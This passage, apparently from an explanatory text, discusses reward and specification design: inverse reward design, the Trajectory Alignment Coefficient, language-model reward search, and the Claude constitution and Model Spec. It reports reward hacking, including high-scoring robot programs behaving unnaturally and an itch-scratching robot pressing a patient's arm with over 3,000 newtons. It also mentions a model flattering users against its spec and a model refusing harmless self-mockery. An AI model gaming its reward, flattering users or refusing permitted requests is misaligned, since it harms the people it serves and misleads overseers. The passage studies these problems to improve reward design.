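Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers can test a reward function in only a few settings. They propose that a robot should treat the written function as evidence of what its designer wanted, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the training setting:

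P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. β measures how competent we assume the designer to be. If β is 0, the designer writes a reward function at random, and if it is high, they nearly always write one of the best available. We can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

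Suppose a robot can reach its target in training by crossing six squares of dirt or three of grass. Its designer sets a penalty of 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, for a total penalty of 6 instead of 9. The training environment has no lava, so the designer never thinks about it and in effect sets its penalty to 0.

Say we are sure about the dirt, but think the true penalty for grass could equally well be 3 or 1, and the true penalty for lava 0 or 20. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the designer could have written only two functions, one that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the grass route. With β at 1, the probability that they would write the first is:

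- e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹) = 0.95, if grass really costs 3
- e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³) = 0.05, if grass really costs 1

Given the written function, we are therefore 95% confident that the penalty for grass is 3. The two possible penalties for lava remain equally likely, because neither route crosses lava.

Now the robot has to choose between crossing two squares of lava and six of dirt. If it follows the written function literally, it crosses the lava without penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it compare each route's worst case across the plausible true rewards. The worst-case penalty is 40 for the lava route and 6 for the dirt route, so the robot takes the dirt. In their simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to give different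 readings.

This automates the check we applied to the drug case, where we trusted only verdicts that held across a number's whole range. It doesn't stop a designer from fitting a function too closely to the training settings, but it limits how much the robot relies on that function elsewhere. It also makes the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

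The method also needs a value for β, which we can't get from the written function. With β at 0.1, our confidence that the penalty for grass is 3 falls from 95% to 57%. Any behaviour fits any values under suitable assumptions about a person's rationality, so someone has to decide how much to trust the designer. The simulations didn't test that decision on people, because the researchers simulated the designer as well as the robot.

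In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), human participants used sliders to set the reward weights for several small grid worlds. Sometimes they looked for one reward function that worked in every world, and sometimes they wrote a separate function for each and let inverse reward design combine them. The separate functions took less time and led to better behaviour. A designer who works this way doesn't have to keep adjusting one function until it matches every case, because the method is designed for functions that are only roughly right.

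### Scoring a reward against people's choices

Another remedy is to test the reward function before training anything with it. Suppose an expert has watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better clip in each. We can add up the reward for each clip and count how often the function agrees with the expert. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is:

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

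A function that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the weights themselves.

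The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Its reward function has eight weights. All 11 participants watched 15 pairs of clips with an expert's choices and could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained programs with each participant's final weights. Programs trained with those six participants' weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042).

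This is encouraging, because landing on the pad is a separate test from agreeing with the expert, but the groups were tiny. The standard error in the second group was also 20%. With five people, that is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked in that group, the gap would have halved.

The coefficient should make it harder to overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm, since nobody has to run the algorithm to calculate it. This is a reasonable expectation, but Muslimani and colleagues didn't report a comparison of the finished weights across algorithms in their main results. A designer can still overfit to the expert's choices. If someone chose between the clips in 15 pairs by tossing a coin, there would be about a 60% chance that some setting of eight weights agreed with all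 15 choices, assuming that the weights can be positive or negative and that no clips are alike in some special way. With 148 pairs, the number the expert judged, the chance is practically zero. Perfect agreement on a short list of cases is therefore weak evidence that the weights capture what the expert cares about.

Participants also found the work slow. Those who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, and those who didn't changed them 50 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which searches for the weights automatically. Soft-TAC caps the penalty for choices that the reward function gets badly wrong. Under the standard method, that penalty keeps growing with the size of the error, so a few mistaken choices can pull the weights a long way.

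In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers labelled the faster of two laps as better, then trained drivers with the rewards each method learned. The Soft-TAC drivers averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for the standard method and 276.0 for the game's existing reward. In Lunar Lander, the two methods didn't differ reliably.

Capping the penalty guards against overfitting to scattered mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version, mistaken labels don't change the best reward function as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. That condition fails for a prejudice that most labellers share.

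Otherwise, Soft-TAC mainly makes fitting faster, whatever the target. When the researchers labelled aggressive driving as better, it learned a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost none on avoiding collisions. When they labelled timid driving as better, it learned no weight on overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4, but neither result is evidence of how anyone should drive.

### Letting a language model revise the reward

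Engineers can also hand the whole cycle of trial and error to a language model, which writes a reward function as code and revises it based on how the trained programs behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods of this kind on simulated robotics tasks. In most of them, the model wrote eight reward functions in each of five rounds, so a single search trained 40 programs. By comparison, Booth's participants each tried about four reward functions.

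The study measured how far each round's best function was from the reward function supplied with the task, which the language model hadn't seen. On ten robot-arm tasks, revision rarely brought the two closer. Across the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. Closeness also didn't predict how well the trained programs scored. The search found rewards that trained successful programs without recovering the supplied reward function.

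This is a problem because the scores didn't always measure what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained programs and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally. On simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 programs earned more than 75% of the available reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

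The supplied reward functions were part of the problem. The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as high as the trained ones. Moving away from such a reward function isn't necessarily a mistake, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest will exploit flaws in the score more thoroughly than a person who tries four functions in an hour.

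We can't tell from the study whether automated revision reduces the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, because it used one fixed learning algorithm for each set of tasks. The researchers did check for overfitting in their two new search methods. They had developed the methods by experimenting on a few tasks, and the methods still ranked first and second when the researchers left those tasks out. This is good evidence that the methods work on similar tasks, but not that the reward functions they produce would work with another learning algorithm.

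### Values written in words

Developers of language models also use ordinary sentences to describe the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to create training examples and rank responses. The document therefore partly serves as a utility function, but a person or model has to interpret it before using it to rank responses.

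The first version of Claude's constitution, from 2023, consisted of instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced it partly because Claude struggled to apply the company's guidelines to new situations. The version published in January 2026 is 84 pages long and relies more on principles, although it keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, write that it is meant mainly for Claude itself to read and tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them.

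Giving a model the reason for a rule can help when the rule fits a case badly. Suppose a model must recommend a doctor whenever a user mentions chest pain, and a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a character has chest pain from a heart attack. The rule literally applies, but a model that has also been given the reason for it, that the user may be in danger, can treat this case differently. However, applying a reason takes more judgment than applying a rule, and two readers may apply the same reason differently.

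OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it writes mainly for people to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for spelling out rules instead of relying on a capable model to infer them. Intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values to make. A model told only to be "helpful and safe" would decide for itself which requests to refuse, and people would have no text to argue about. The model also rarely has full information about a user's situation, and published rules help outsiders tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or intended.

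The Spec has a few rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI compares this to a constitution with case law, since no text can anticipate every case and later rulings have to settle the rest.

A company that states its principles first can still revise them later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. In October 2025, for example, the company extended its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18. People can judge such changes without knowing what prompted them. Even someone who has never seen a chatbot encourage a delusion can understand why it shouldn't.

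Designers can also remove a rule when the reason for it no longer applies. The Spec once advised models to show their working before answering hard problems that needed calculation, because earlier models did better that way. Newer models learn to do this in training. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. A designer who had kept such advice only to protect a favourite result would have had no reason to remove it.

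### Whether the words settle new cases

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, though a small part of the improvement arises because it judged the older models by rules written after their release. The tests check whether models follow the Spec where somebody has decided what it requires. They are less informative about cases where careful readers would disagree, and OpenAI lists such ambiguities among its reasons for revising the text.

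We could test whether a text settles new cases by giving it to several people, showing them cases its authors hadn't considered, and comparing their answers. The study of robot rewards included something similar on a very small scale. Its written instructions described what each robot should achieve but usually not how. The two researchers' ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, and 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. These figures are rough, since there were only two raters and both were authors of the study. But they fit what we would expect if the instructions settled the first question better than the second.

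Limiting the scope of a set of principles can hide their failure to settle cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. As with the three unusual grants that the director left out, excluding these models is fair only if their uses differ in ways that matter to the principles.

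### Extracting principles from choices

Inverse Constitutional AI works in the opposite direction, deriving principles from choices people have already made. It starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred in each pair. A language model proposes principles that might explain these choices, and the method keeps those that best reproduce them as a short constitution.

Such principles are deliberately fitted to choices people have already made, and they have no independent support unless someone adds it. Suppose people compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the longer answer 70 times and the more accurate one 68 times. A method that ranks principles only by how well they match those choices would put "prefer longer answers" first. That principle may describe the choices accurately, but hardly anyone would defend it as an ideal.

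This can make the method useful for finding errors. A company that trained a model directly on the 100 choices might never notice that it was rewarding length. Once somebody writes that principle down, people can reject it, just as our straight line through the spring measurements exposed the misread ruler. The extracted principles help us find problems in the data, but we still need other reasons to decide which of them a model should follow.

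We also can't use a close match to choose between principles that rarely conflict in the data. If the longer answer was the more accurate one in 95 of the 100 pairs, preferring the longer answer and preferring the more accurate one will reproduce nearly the same choices. The two principles lead to different choices when a model has to choose between a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one. Hadfield-Menell's robot faced the same problem when its two sensors began to give conflicting readings. It avoided relying on either one alone, but a company could instead collect more pairs in which length and accuracy conflict.

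People who write a constitution in advance can give a reason for preferring accuracy without looking at any data, but they may overlook something that users' choices would have revealed, such as how much users dislike being lectured. Comparing written principles with those inferred from choices is more informative than relying on either alone. Where they conflict, someone has to decide whether the written principle or the recorded choices are mistaken.

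### When a correction shows what was meant

Engineers have a good defence against the charge of tuning. Nobody can list everything they care about before seeing how a machine behaves, so engineers often discover what they meant by correcting a specification after a failure. Knox and colleagues criticize designing rewards by trial and error, but accept it in two situations. One is when a designer adjusts extra rewards that serve only to help the program learn, and keeps them separate from the statement of the goal. The other is when the program's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of the goal, and the designer changes the reward only to match that understanding.

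He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, build this defence into a method. A designer writes a reward function that works in a few settings, and the method treats it as evidence about the true goal, as inverse reward design does. It then proposes a new setting where the designer's answer would be especially informative, often one where the current function fails. The designer revises the function, and each revision becomes further evidence. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour more quickly in settings the designer hadn't used.

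Testing on settings that weren't used for tuning is important because a revision that repairs only the observed failure would pass any test based on that failure. Suppose a self-driving car keeps switching lanes, and its engineer tries to fix this by penalizing lane changes. Some of the published reward functions discouraged lane changes, and Knox and colleagues object that such a penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

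The engineer may conclude that the lane switching was a problem because it made the passengers uncomfortable, and that the original function had left comfort out. Adding a penalty for sharp acceleration in any direction fixes the switching and also discourages harsh braking, which nobody had complained about yet, while still letting the car change lanes smoothly. Both repairs are post hoc, but only this one is based on something the engineer has learned about the goal.

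The defence fails if the engineer changes the goal because the program found it hard to learn. Suppose the car hardly ever moves because it still drives badly and the penalty for collisions is high. Lowering the penalty will get the car moving, but the engineer hasn't learned that collisions matter less. Knox and colleagues suggest recording the true penalty, training with a lower one at first, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

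Written specifications allow the same shortcut. OpenAI treats a conflict between a model's trained behaviour and its Model Spec as a serious bug, and may resolve it by changing either one. Suppose a rule against abusive language leads a model to refuse when a user asks it to make fun of them. The refusal shows that the rule was meant to prevent only unwanted abuse, so OpenAI can let users waive it, as the Spec now generally does. The same reasoning applies to a screenwriter who wants an insulting character. But suppose training produces a model that flatters users, against the Spec's guidance, and the flattery is hard to remove. Changing the Spec to permit flattery would also end the conflict, even though nobody had learned that they wanted flattery after all.
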